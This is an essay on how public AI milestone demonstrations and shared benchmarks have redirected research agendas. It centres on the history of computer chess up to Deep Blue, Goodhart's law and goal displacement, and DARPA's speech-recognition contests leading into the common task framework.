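# How headline milestone demonstrations have redirected AI research agendas

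## What a milestone demonstration is and how it could redirect research

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things people do by thinking, such as playing chess, translating Russian or proving theorems. Since the 1950s, AI researchers and the companies and governments that fund them have used public demonstrations to mark the field's progress. When a machine beats a world champion or earns a gold-medal score in a mathematics contest, newspapers report that AI has reached a new stage.

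People who study AI disagree about how milestone demonstrations affect research. Some argue that researchers end up working toward the milestone and forget the goal it stood for. Others argue that shared public targets produced much of the field's progress. A third group thinks the milestones only show what computing power and money had already made possible.

A research agenda is what a field or laboratory works on, as seen in its funding, staffing, methods and stated goals. A demonstration redirects an agenda if it causes a change that would not have happened, or would have happened later, without it.

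### Demonstrations, experiments, benchmarks and products

A milestone demonstration is a public achievement by an AI system, on a task that outsiders recognise as hard, which someone presents as a landmark of progress. Many of these demonstrations use a contest or exam that already exists for humans, because outsiders already know it. *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2014) points out that the public readily accepts success on a familiar test, while a measure that researchers invent needs explaining and arouses suspicion. It also warns that people then jump to the conclusion that a program which passes a test has the intelligence of a human who passes it. Results on familiar tests are therefore easy to misread, since no program has the same mix of strengths and weaknesses as any human being.

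People run experiments to find something out and stage demonstrations to convince an audience. The sociologist Harry Collins wrote about this difference in a 1988 paper on public experiments and displays of virtuosity. One of the clearest examples comes from outside computing. In *Crash!*, Collins and Pinch (2002) describe how Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), which moved spent nuclear fuel by rail, drove a diesel train at a hundred miles an hour into one of its fuel flasks in 1984, while millions watched on television. The board's brochure for the day, *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (CEGB, 1984), states that the purpose was to demonstrate the board's confidence in the transport of the fuel. By then the engineers had spent much of a four-year, £4 million programme on more than a hundred tests of flask components, models and other pieces. Those tests had already taught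 them what they needed to know, and the crash was meant to convince people who would not take an engineer's word for it.

AI demonstrations are often riskier for the people who stage them. IBM's chess computer lost its first match against the world champion, in 1996, and won the second. A demonstration's outcome can be as uncertain as an experiment's, but the two differ in purpose and audience.

One piece of work can also serve both purposes. Google-owned DeepMind trained a program to play the video game Breakout and reported the result in *Nature* in 2015. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis also showed the program in a lecture at Oxford, and a documentary film later used the footage. *Remaking Intelligence?* (Sormani, 2022) analyses the film sequence shot by shot. Hassabis tells the audience that after three hundred games the program plays about as well as any human. Then the program finds a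 better strategy, digging a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and Hassabis speaks of the "potential for general AI". The journal article made a claim about video games to specialists, whereas the film uses the same program to get a general audience thinking about intelligence more broadly. Sormani's close reading of this one video shows how the film makes its case, but not how many viewers accepted it. *Interfacing AlphaGo* (Sormani, 2023) also treats DeepMind's best-known match, at the board game Go, as a technology demonstration.

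A benchmark is a fixed task with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare different systems repeatedly. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, add that a research community has to adopt it as a shared framework. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, describe an early case that shows the advantage of a shared test. Around 1960, several American laboratories had programs that read handwritten characters, but each had tested its program only on its own samples. Two researchers at Bell Labs collected letters and digits from fifty people, put them on punch cards and tried other teams' methods on them. One method, which its inventors had reported as 78.4% accurate, was only 19.6% accurate on these samples, a drop that a public demonstration on the inventors' own samples would not have revealed.

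Benchmarks and demonstrations overlap. Orr and Kang explain that a dataset often becomes a benchmark because a successful team happened to use it and later teams had to compare themselves with that team. A benchmark result can also become a demonstration when a company announces it as a landmark. Raji and colleagues cite Microsoft's January 2021 statement that its language model DeBERTa had passed "an important milestone toward general AI" by surpassing the human score on a set of English comprehension tasks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that many highly visible benchmarks do nothing except mislead the public into seeing AI as ever more human-like and shut outsiders out of the discussion. The claim that they do nothing else is hard to reconcile with the Bell Labs case, but the paper makes a fair point that a score, like a demonstration, can impress people who never ask what the test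 contained.

Finally, a product launch gives people something to use, and its makers judge it by users and revenue. It does not need to involve a set task.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, easily fits the definition. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs with a yearly contest, is a benchmark, but one result on it might count as a demonstration. In 2012 the contest was won by a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical connections. Even that fits awkwardly, since recognising a dog in a photograph does not strike most people as hard, and the outsiders it impressed were at first mostly other researchers. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, does not fit. It had no set task or pass mark, and OpenAI introduced it as a "research preview". It is still a useful comparison, because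 if a launch alone redirected as much money and as many people as the famous contests did, the contest format may matter less than its admirers and critics suppose.

The table lists the main milestone demonstrations from 1954 to 2025 that meet the definition, plus the 2012 result as a borderline case. The last column gives the larger goal that makers or commentators attached to each.

| Date | Task | Makers | Goal |
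|---|---|---|---|
| January 1954 | Translating some sixty Russian sentences into English | Georgetown University and IBM | Automatic translation |
| July 1958 | Learning to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right | Frank Rosenblatt, with US Navy money (Perceptron) | Machines that learn to perceive |
| May 1997 | Beating the world chess champion | IBM (Deep Blue) | Machines that think |
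| February 2011 | Beating two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* | IBM (Watson) | Answering questions in everyday language |
| Autumn 2012 | Sorting photographs into a thousand categories | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | General visual recognition |
| March 2016 | Beating Lee Sedol, a leading professional, at Go | Google DeepMind (AlphaGo) | General-purpose learning |
| November 2020 | Predicting the shapes of proteins | DeepMind (AlphaFold 2) | Faster biology and drug discovery |
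| July 2025 | Reaching a gold-medal score on the International Mathematical Olympiad | Google DeepMind and OpenAI, separately | General reasoning |

Protein prediction differs in kind from the games, because biologists had wanted to know the shapes of proteins for decades before DeepMind took up the problem. Nobody needed another winner at chess or *Jeopardy!*, and those victories mattered for what they seemed to show about machines. It is harder to ask whether a result in protein prediction distracted anyone from the real goal, because the result is itself a piece of science.

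### Four things a demonstration could change

Funding is the most obvious way a milestone demonstration can redirect research. According to the Computer History Museum, Kai-Fu Lee, an AI researcher and venture capitalist, argues that the 2016 Go match was China's "Sputnik moment" and led the country to put billions of dollars into AI research. Sponsors sometimes use funding to redirect research deliberately, through a contest rather than a milestone. According to Raji and colleagues, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology spent more than $6.5 million between 1993 and 1998 on a face-recognition challenge to draw researchers to a technology that the Department of Defense wanted.

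A milestone can also redirect researchers, with or without new funding. Orr and Kang describe a contest from late 2023, on the Google-owned site Kaggle, to build a program that spots machine-written essays. It attracted 2,516 teams for a little over $110,000 in prizes, or less than $50 per team. Public targets evidently draw people for reasons besides pay, and a famous milestone might do so on a larger scale, as students choose a specialism or a laboratory assembles a team to match a rival. This matters separately from funding because experienced researchers are scarce, and a government that doubles a budget in a year cannot double their number as quickly.

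Third, a milestone demonstration could change which methods researchers prefer. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, offers a parallel from biology. After geneticists made the fruit fly their standard laboratory animal, research on heredity, which the fly was good for studying, came to dominate, and embryology was neglected. In AI, *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an "iron rule" under which researchers justify a new algorithm largely by beating the best existing score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports work by Koch and Peterson on the possible harms of such a rule. Several established families of methods, including Bayesian networks and support vector machines, faded quickly after the boom in deep learning (the training of large neural networks) around 2014. Koch and Peterson partly blame benchmarks that suit deep learning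 and on which researchers can reliably score higher by making models bigger. They argue that when only a record score earns a prestigious publication, the safest choice is to improve a proven method a little. They may be right, but the older methods may also have faded because deep learning worked better on problems that people cared about.

The fourth is attention to safety work, meaning research and engineering to keep AI systems under control, within their developers' intentions and hard to misuse. Safety work needs many of the same researchers, computers and management time as work on the next milestone, so a laboratory in a hurry might neglect it. But a startling demonstration might also persuade a government or a donor that dangerous systems are nearer than they had thought, and lead them to fund safety research they would not otherwise have funded. In principle, either effect could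 be larger.

### When the measure takes over from the goal

Critics of milestone demonstrations rely on two ideas that are older than most of the milestones, and schools illustrate both. Suppose a government wants children to learn, and judges each school by the share of pupils who get at least a grade C in the final exam. As long as nothing depends on the figure, it is a fair guide to the teaching. Once a school's reputation depends on it, teachers have a reason to concentrate on pupils at the border between D and C and give less time to those far above or below. The pass rate then rises but becomes a worse measure of how much the children have learned.

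That is Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The version most people quote is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, credits that wording to Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on the auditing of British universities. In AI, Orr and Kang mention a dataset, commonly used to train language models, that turned out to contain questions from a well-known language test. A model that has seen the questions will score well without understanding language any better.

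Goal displacement happens when people come to want a measure of a goal, or a means of reaching it, in place of the goal itself. The sociologist Robert Merton described it in bureaucracies. An organisation trains its officials to respect rules so that they will be reliable, and in time they respect the rules for their own sake. In Merton's words, "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, gives the case of Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot on Admiral Byrd's American expedition to the South Pole. The US authorities refused Balchen citizenship papers because the voyage had interrupted the five years' continuous residence that the law required. In the school, displacement has happened when a teacher sincerely believes that the job is to raise the pass rate.

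Goodhart's law and goal displacement often apply together, but they are different criticisms and need different evidence. A machine that wins at chess is good at chess, however single-mindedly its builders pursued the win. Goodhart's law concerns the inference from skill at chess to intelligence, which may fail. Displacement concerns whether the builders still cared about intelligence by the time they won, which a historian would judge from their papers, grant applications and later work.

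### What would show redirection

Most claims that a landmark changed AI rest on the fact that money, people or methods moved after it. This is weak evidence, because the movement may have begun earlier. In the Computer History Museum's account, deep search through possible moves, the technique behind Deep Blue, was already declining as a dominant theme of AI in the 1980s, and chess programs had become largely irrelevant to the wider field by the time of the match. The 1997 match therefore did not start researchers' move to other work. A landmark and the movement after it may also have a common cause, since cheaper and faster computers can produce a landmark and attract investors in the same year. And people remember the landmarks that a boom followed but forget the ones after which nothing happened, which makes landmarks in general look more influential than they are.

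Better evidence comes in three forms. The first is a dated record of a decision that cites the demonstration, such as a budget paper, meeting minutes or an internal memo reassigning staff. Private documents written soon after the event are stronger evidence than speeches, because officials like to attach a famous event to a plan they had already drawn up. The second is a comparison group, meaning a country, field or laboratory that resembles the affected one but that the demonstration did not reach. This is hard to find in AI, where news of a landmark reaches everyone within a day. The third is a trend that changes at the event, such as a yearly count of grants, hires or papers that grows at a steady rate for years and then departs from it. Detecting such a change requires several years of figures before and after the event, and something else that happened in the same year could have caused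 it.

Lee knows the Chinese industry at first hand, but also has an investor's interest in the claim that the Go match led to new AI spending in China. A planning document that names the match as a reason for new spending would make the claim much stronger. The claim would also be stronger if AI spending after March 2016 rose faster in China than in countries where few people play Go, and if Chinese spending jumped at that date instead of growing steadily through it. Even if the match only brought forward by three years a programme that was coming anyway, that counts as redirection, because the change would not have happened when it did without the match.

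A clean break of this kind would be evidence against the view that demonstrations only display what computing power and money had already made possible. It would not settle the disagreement between the other two camps, which both expect landmarks to redirect research but differ over whether the new direction is better. That depends on what researchers learned from the landmark's task and what they stopped studying to work on it.

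## The view that the contest replaces the goal: computer chess

Computer chess is the best case for critics of milestone demonstrations. The people who first proposed it wrote down what they hoped to learn, so critics can compare those aims with the nearly half a century of programs and tournaments between the original papers and Deep Blue's victory in 1997.

### What chess was for

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published the first article on programming a computer to play chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), he admitted that the problem was perhaps "of no practical importance", but he hoped that solving it would act as a "wedge" for opening up harder problems. The paper lists eight kinds of machine that might follow, including ones that route telephone calls, translate between languages, orchestrate a melody and make logical deductions.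 Shannon considered chess a good place to start because its rules and goal are exact, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult, and it suits a digital machine. People also generally believe that chess takes thought, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking.

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon were among the founders of AI. In a 1958 paper that Ensmenger quotes, they valued a chess program only so far as it was a "deliberate attempt to simulate human thought processes". The program had to find good moves by reasoning as people do. Simon thought that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

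Whether the contest replaced the goal depends on whose goal is meant. Shannon wanted methods that would work on other problems, and thought a program should suit the strengths of a computer, which meant more brute calculation than a person would do. A machine that played nothing like a human could satisfy him if its methods helped with translation or telephone routing. The same machine would fail by the standard of Newell, Shaw and Simon, even if it won, because it did not play like a human.

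### How a program chooses a move

A chess program cannot search to the end of the game. Shannon estimated about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand continuations and a forty-move game gives 10^120. Ensmenger uses 38 legal moves and 84 plies (a ply is one move by one player) and gets 10^134 positions. The product is closer to 10^133, and Ensmenger assumes in the calculation that Deep Blue searched a million moves a second but later reports 200 million positions a second. Neither error changes the conclusion. If every atom in the universe (10^75 of them, by Ensmenger's count) had searched at Deep Blue's real speed since the Big Bang, together they would have covered less than one part in 10^31 of the game.

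So a program has to stop early and estimate who is ahead. Shannon proposed an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. It counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, takes off half a point for each weak pawn, and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. The score is White's total minus Black's, so a positive score favours White.

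Shannon then described two ways to search. A Type A program examines every possible move to a fixed depth. A Type B program ignores moves that do not look worth exploring and follows forcing ones, such as checks and captures, until the position settles. Shannon preferred Type B and predicted that a Type A program would be "both slow and a weak player". Looking three moves ahead for each side would require examining about a billion positions, which would take more than sixteen minutes per move at a million positions a second. Human masters examine far fewer positions. When the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked masters to think aloud over a position, the one whose session Shannon reports considered 44 positions in all.

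Both types choose between moves by a rule called minimax. White assumes that Black will always make the reply that is worst for White, and picks the move whose worst outcome is best. Shannon illustrated this rule with a tree in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The right-hand column below shows Shannon's values, and the middle column shows one set of scores that would produce them.

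| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +4, +3 | +1 |
| B | −7, +2, +5 | −7 |
| C | −2, −6, +1 | −6 |

White plays A. Move B could lead to +5, but only if Black blunders.

Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. The program scores all three replies to A and finds that A is worth +1. The first reply to B scores −7. Black can therefore hold White to −7 or worse after B, so B cannot beat A, and the program skips the other two replies. The first reply to C scores −2, which rules out C in the same way. The program has scored only five of the nine positions. The saving depends on trying good moves early. Had the program started with B, then tried C and then A, it would have scored all nine positions, because no reply would have scored as low as the best value found so far.

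Several people found versions of alpha-beta pruning in the late 1950s, including Newell, Shaw and Simon, and John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". According to a passage by McCarthy in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, later work proved that alpha-beta always gives the same answer as minimax. McCarthy adds that human players also prune this way, although Turing and Shannon had not noticed it.

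### Why tournaments rewarded speed

With the best possible move ordering, a pruned search of depth *d* (an even number) with *b* moves in each position needs to score 2*b*^(*d*/2) − 1 positions instead of *b*^*d*. For 40 moves per position and a depth of eight plies, the full tree has about 6.6 trillion final positions, and a perfectly ordered pruned search scores about 5 million of them. At Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second, the full search would take nine hours and the pruned search about a fortieth of a second.

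No real program orders its moves perfectly, so actual searches fall somewhere in between. But alpha-beta made fast hardware attractive because, by the formula, each extra ply takes only a little over six times as much computing with perfect ordering, compared with 40 times without pruning. At three minutes a move, Deep Blue could examine some 36 billion positions, enough for between six and seven plies without pruning and between twelve and thirteen with pruning and perfect ordering.

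Ensmenger writes that the performance of minimax programs rose in proportion to hardware speed. That is true of positions searched per second but not of search depth, since doubling the speed adds at most about four-tenths of a ply. Still, a programmer with a faster machine could expect a better player without any new ideas about chess. Programmers could not count on this with selective search. A Type B program discards moves on a guess (forward pruning), and it occasionally discards the winning move. In a tournament, one such mistake can lose a game that the program was winning.

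Around 1969 David Slate and Larry Atkin, who wrote one of the leading programs, gave up forward pruning and examined every move. Their Chess 4.0 won the early American computer championships, and other programmers then almost entirely abandoned Type B. The gap in speed kept growing. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, remarks in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that good chess programmers pay a great deal of attention to speed. He had at first wanted to see what would happen if a machine of the class of Belle, an earlier chess computer, ran a thousand times faster. By the formula above, that speedup is worth less than four extra plies. Deep Blue ended up with 480 custom chess chips and would have taken five seconds to do the billion-position search that Shannon had put at sixteen minutes.

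Ensmenger's history explains why this reward was so hard to resist. Chess had institutions that other areas of AI lacked. Its notation made centuries of recorded games readable by machine, and its tournaments had settled rules and were open to programs. From the 1960s, the US Chess Federation also used the Elo rating, which gives each player a number based on results. Researchers in language understanding had no comparable way to prove that this year's program was better than last year's. When the Lighthill Report, a harsh British review, led to cuts in AI funding in the 1970s, a field with steady public progress had an obvious advantage.

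Public chess games also let AI researchers respond to criticism without addressing it. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's claims and mocked its chess programs, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old. Researchers arranged a game between Dreyfus and MacHack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Dreyfus lost. A bulletin for AI researchers celebrated the result in a headline. As Ensmenger points out, Dreyfus had never claimed to play well, and the game had no bearing on the larger argument.

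From 1980, the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. Ensmenger argues that it accelerated the narrow focus on beating people. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, five graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University won one of the prize's lower tiers, worth $10,000, in 1989 for Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue. The Los Angeles Times reported in *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize* that Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane received the full sum in July 1997. IBM had spent millions of dollars on Deep Blue, so the prize money can hardly have driven the final stage, though publicity might have justified the expense.

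Ensmenger finds IBM's conduct after the match the most telling part of the story. IBM took the machine apart after six games against a single opponent and never explained its workings to the satisfaction of other researchers. A scientific instrument that had just produced its best result would normally stay in use. Some of these details are overstated. According to AI Business (*25 Years Ago Today*), IBM retired the machine some months after the match, and one of its two towers went to the Smithsonian. A smaller version, Deep Blue Junior, toured and played exhibition games, and Hsu's 1999 article set out the design of the chips. But IBM did stop once it had won, and a company that wanted to learn more about chess or thinking would have had reasons to continue.

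### McCarthy's racing fruit flies

The best-known version of the complaint comes from inside the field. A month after the match, McCarthy (1997) reviewed a history of computer chess by the programmer and tournament organiser Monty Newborn. *AI as Sport*, his review, cites the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod's saying that chess is the *Drosophila*, or fruit fly, of AI. McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years after 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. He said this would have produced some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

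McCarthy named three things that human players do and that programs would need for problems harder than chess.

Forward pruning means examining only the promising moves, as people must because they cannot look at every move. Chess programs could stop doing this because a chess position offers only about 40 moves. A Go position can offer up to 361, so even a computer has to choose which ones to examine.

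People also reason by analogy. An early Soviet program skipped a move if it resembled one already found to be bad in a similar position, unless something had changed to make the move viable. Later developers dropped this technique, and their programs, in McCarthy's words, spent most of their time "rejecting the same moves millions of times apiece".

Finally, players divide the board, analysing the king's side and the queen's side somewhat separately and then considering how the two interact. McCarthy imagines chess on a board 8 squares deep and 32 wide. Humans would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, while programs of the existing kind could not search it deeply. If a board four times as wide offers four times as many moves, a machine that reached twelve plies on the normal board would reach fewer than nine on the wide one. Programmers had never worked out how to make a computer divide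 the board as humans do, and McCarthy complains that tournaments gave them no reason to try.

Others had reached similar conclusions while the race was still under way. At a conference panel that Levinson, Hsu and colleagues (1991) wrote up as *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence*, Tony Marsland of the University of Alberta said that nobody had significantly improved the method of analogies in fifteen years, or even tried simple forms of it in a serious chess program. His colleague Jonathan Schaeffer said that speed and results were so closely linked that programmers chose short projects, such as making the part that lists legal moves 10% faster, over long ones, such as programs that learn. Both men had experience in competitive chess programming, which makes their testimony stronger than an outsider's.

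As a remedy, McCarthy proposed that tournaments admit only programs that run under severe limits on computation, for instance one second per move on a single model of personal computer. Entrants could then no longer win by buying more computing power and would have to find better ideas.

The proposal is good but has an obvious weakness. Using identical machines with identical clocks removes the reward for hardware, but an entrant still gains by making the move-lister 10% faster, so Schaeffer's problem partly remains. At the 1991 panel, David Wilkins of SRI International, a research institute in California, had proposed a more radical design that drew on ideas from researcher Barney Pell. The organisers would invent a new chess-like game and give the programs its rules only when the match began. Nobody could spend years tuning an evaluation function in advance, so the programs would have to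 work out for themselves what a good position looks like. This format would reward generality, which Shannon had originally wanted from chess.

### How much of AI was playing chess

Ensmenger extends the argument from computer chess to AI research as a whole, claiming that chess, and deep search in particular, dominated the field in the middle of the twentieth century and overshadowed other problems. Evidence for this would include the share of AI's money and researchers that went into chess. Ensmenger counts hundreds of papers, thousands of programs and millions of games, but the number of programs is a poor measure of budgets. For example, Peter Jennings wrote a chess program in 1976 that fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory, and versions of it for home computers sold more than 50,000 copies without taking a researcher away from another problem.

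The limited evidence suggests that the share was small. Graduate students built Deep Thought. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the 1997 rematch, IBM's team had five members plus the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who worked on it full-time from August 1996. IBM spent millions, but it had computers to advertise, and there is no sign that it would otherwise have spent the money on theories of human thought. Wilkins listed what chess had given AI and found the results impressive "considering the lack of funding for chess".

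McCarthy's recollections support the same conclusion. In the 1970s he explained to a manager at DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, how a student's program for finding checkmates contributed to the recognition of complex patterns in general. The manager accepted this but asked that the student not acknowledge the agency's support in the dissertation. McCarthy also told the story, without naming the agency, in his 1982 notes, *Chess as the Drosophila of artificial intelligence*, where he wrote that funders were too afraid of being accused of wasting money, although he knew of no actual accusations. A single anecdote is weak evidence about a whole system of funding, and DARPA did pay for the work. Still, chess seems unlikely to have dominated a field whose main American sponsor did not want to be publicly associated with chess research.

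In the 1982 notes, McCarthy also says that most people who wrote chess programs had sporting motives, and later commercial ones, "perhaps" because funders were shy of supporting the work. On that account, a lack of funding, rather than tournaments, turned chess programming away from science. Scientists could not easily get money to use chess as a laboratory, and the people who stayed were the ones who enjoyed winning or could sell the result. They often did not write papers. If McCarthy was right, funding chess research in 1975 would have helped the science more than reforming a tournament in 1997.

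By the end of the 1980s, both sides could see that computer chess and AI research had separated. Donskoy and Schaeffer (1989) wrote that computer chess was no longer a prominent application of AI research. Two years later, the panel complained that AI researchers did not appreciate the field. People who feel ignored may exaggerate, but these accounts are the opposite of what one would expect if chess had taken over AI's research agenda.

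Even without taking much money, chess could have done harm by shaping what the public and younger researchers thought AI was. Ensmenger shows that computing firms in the 1950s and 1960s looked for chess players when hiring programmers, and that people in the industry assumed chess skill meant general intelligence. This may have narrowed researchers' idea of their subject. But that is a claim about culture, and nobody has identified a research programme that failed to get going because of chess.

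### What the chess programmers answered

Chess programmers have not generally accepted that they took the wrong approach. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* collects several of their replies, the bluntest from the programmer Anthony Cozzie. McCarthy had written that Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player. Cozzie answers that this counts only the moves a person consciously considers. On the usual theory, a strong player's brain matches the position against several hundred thousand remembered ones, which takes far more computation than an alpha-beta search. If so, Deep Blue used less computation than a strong human player. De Groot's master looked at 44 positions and Deep Blue at billions, but no one knows how to measure the computation the master needed to choose those 44.

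Cozzie also argues that races do no harm to anyone who wants to study flies, because a researcher with a better idea could always apply for a grant and try it. The DARPA story partly counters this, but some researchers did what Cozzie describes. In his review, McCarthy himself names Donald Michie, Ivan Bratko and others who used chess to study intelligence and ignored tournaments. Robert Levinson, who chaired the 1991 panel, was working on Morph, a program that looked only one ply ahead and learned patterns from its own games.

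None of these programs came close to beating the fast ones, which is the basis of the programmers' strongest reply. Schaeffer, the critic of 1991, later wrote with Graham Kendall that other AI approaches to chess had been "largely ineffective". He had also told the panel that conventional methods would not beat the world champion in a match for a long time, and that the right position could fool even a machine a thousand times faster. Deep Blue won such a match six years after the panel, proving wrong the people who had thought that chess needed human-like understanding.

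Poor play would not have mattered much for Newell, Shaw and Simon's purposes, because a program can play badly and still model human thinking accurately, just as a good model of human memory should forget things. It matters a good deal for Shannon's purposes, since a method that fails at chess is unlikely to help with harder problems.

In trying to win, the programmers also learned things they had not set out to learn, including something about expert knowledge. Hsu told the panel that capable chess experts had revised Deep Thought's evaluation function several times without significantly improving it, and had occasionally made it worse, because they built in their own prejudices. Hsu's solution was to specify only which features matter, such as isolated pawns, and to set most of the weights using statistics from a database of good games. Marsland thought the rest of AI should adopt direct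 competition too, and proposed it for theorem provers and translation programs. The psychologist Peter Frey went further and concluded that AI should follow computer chess rather than the reverse.

Selective search also returned. A footnote to McCarthy's review acknowledges that Deep Blue did some forward pruning deep in its tree, and the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon* describes most present-day programs as closer to Type A but with some features of Type B. Programmers had dropped selective search, one of McCarthy's three mechanisms, when it lost games, and they brought some of it back when it helped them win. Tournament play evidently did not discourage human-like methods as such.

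Garry Kasparov, who lost to Deep Blue in 1997, agreed in 2018 that its victory had owed little to deep insight and that this had dismayed AI researchers. But he argued that chess had become useful to science again because of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the game and beat the best conventional program while examining far fewer positions. If he is right, the years of competition delayed the scientific study of chess but did not end it.

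### Whose goal changed

Few people in the record of computer chess clearly went through goal displacement as Merton described it. Newell did not go on to build tournament machines. *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) describes a career devoted to a single issue, the nature of the human mind, which Newell pursued through other problems after chess had served its purpose. McCarthy kept calling for scientific work on chess until the race ended. Hsu seems never to have shared the founders' goal. He worked on the engineering problem of making a Belle-class machine a thousand times faster, and he solved it.

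The contest was part of computer chess from early on. In 1958 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The fruit-fly slogan may itself have started as an excuse for a match. McCarthy (1990), in *Chess as the Drosophila of AI*, recalled that Kronrod perhaps used it to placate physicists in Moscow, who were complaining about the computer time taken up by a telegraph match against Stanford, McCarthy's university. Kronrod's institute won 3–1.

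Computer chess lost its original purpose mostly because different people took up the work, rather than because individual researchers changed their goals. Those who wanted to understand thinking left for other problems, and people who wanted to build a champion replaced them in a field that kept the same name.

Murray Campbell's career looks more like a case of the contest replacing the goal. His doctoral thesis, finished at Carnegie Mellon in 1988, was about chunking, which is how experts see a familiar group of pieces as a single unit. This is close to the ability to divide up the board that McCarthy wanted programs to have, and Wilkins listed the thesis among the ideas from chess that had spread to other parts of AI. At about this time Campbell was also building Deep Thought with Hsu. He then moved to IBM and spent the next several years working on the machine that beat Kasparov by examining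 200 million positions a second.

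## The view that shared tests produce progress: from speech recognition to ImageNet

In 1987, while Campbell and Hsu were working on chess machines at Carnegie Mellon, a speech-recognition team there narrowly lost a two-team DARPA contest. The contest introduced a way of testing programs that spread through most of AI, and what followed is the best evidence for the view that public competition produced the field's progress.

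### Why DARPA wanted a score

Funders had little confidence left in speech recognition. In 1966 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Labs, wrote a pessimistic official report on machine translation, the field that the Georgetown demonstration had made famous. According to *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), by the Stanford statistician David Donoho, Pierce's criticism cut American funding for translation research to almost nothing for decades. In 1969 Pierce also attacked speech recognition in a letter to an acoustics journal, writing that "to sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamor."

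DARPA had few ways to tell whether Pierce was right about a given project. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of how AI researchers have judged one another's work, quotes an official account of a DARPA programme of the 1980s. According to that account, the programme's managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work they funded, and researchers avoided embarrassing one another at review meetings, so the managers relied on "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

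Allen Sears, who managed DARPA's speech programme on a small budget, proposed a different system in 1985. Teams would transcribe recordings they had never heard, the most accurate team would get the grant, and all would have to explain their methods to the others. According to the record of a DARPA workshop in March 1987, which the National Bureau of Standards attended, Sears told the teams to expect a good deal of discussion of performance evaluation. Charles Wayne, who had just come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, organised the first contest that year. The standards bureau, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology in 1988, refereed it.

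The Carnegie Mellon team, under Raj Reddy, entered a program that followed hand-written rules about speech. The Massachusetts company BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model. Such a model treats an utterance as a chain of unseen steps, roughly one for each fragment of sound, and learns from recordings how likely each step is to follow another and to produce a given sound. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's model, told Koch and Peterson that linguists used to deride the approach as "dumb engineering". BBN's model won narrowly in 1987, which could have been luck. The next year five more teams took part, and the statistical model beat the rules decisively.

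The scoring was crude. If a speaker says "show every ship in the gulf" and the program prints "show very ship in gulf", it has got one word wrong and omitted another, for an error rate of two in six, or 33%. The missing "the" counts as much as the wrong "very", though only "very" changes the meaning. Even so, the scores settled a dispute that years of argument had not.

Shared tests could produce progress in speech recognition partly because the measure was close to the goal. Unlike a win at chess, an accurate transcript is useful in itself. DARPA had also narrowed the goal beforehand. Researchers who had hoped to explain speech, or the mind, were now doing engineering on a task a sponsor had picked, and one complained that it was "like being in first grade again".

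### The common task method, step by step

The linguist Mark Liberman named this arrangement the common task framework. It has four parts.

1. An organiser collects examples, attaches the right answer to each, and publishes a large share of them. Every team trains its program on this shared data.
2. The organiser keeps other examples back as a hidden test set.
3. Everyone agrees beforehand on one metric, such as the percentage of words wrong.
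4. A referee with no entry in the contest scores each program on the hidden examples and publishes the results.

A small example shows why the test set has to be hidden. Suppose the task is to tell cats from dogs, with 1,000 labelled photographs for training. One program stores all 1,000 with their labels and answers "dog" to any other photograph. Another compares ears and muzzles. On the training photographs, the first program scores 100% and the second 90%, so the first ranks higher even though it is useless on new photographs. On 200 hidden photographs, half of them cats, the first drops to 50% and the second stays at about 90%. Bell Labs researchers found a milder form of this problem around 1960, when they tested other laboratories' character readers on new handwriting.

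Even when the answers are hidden, a team that can submit as often as it likes can get a high score by luck. A program that answers a hundred yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin will get about 50 right. If a team submits a thousand such programs, the chances are better than four in five that at least one will get 65 or more, and the team can report only that one. Contest organisers therefore limit submissions. In 2015 the organisers of the ImageNet contest barred the Chinese company Baidu for a year because a team there had used some thirty accounts to make about 200 submissions in under six months, when the rules allowed two a week.

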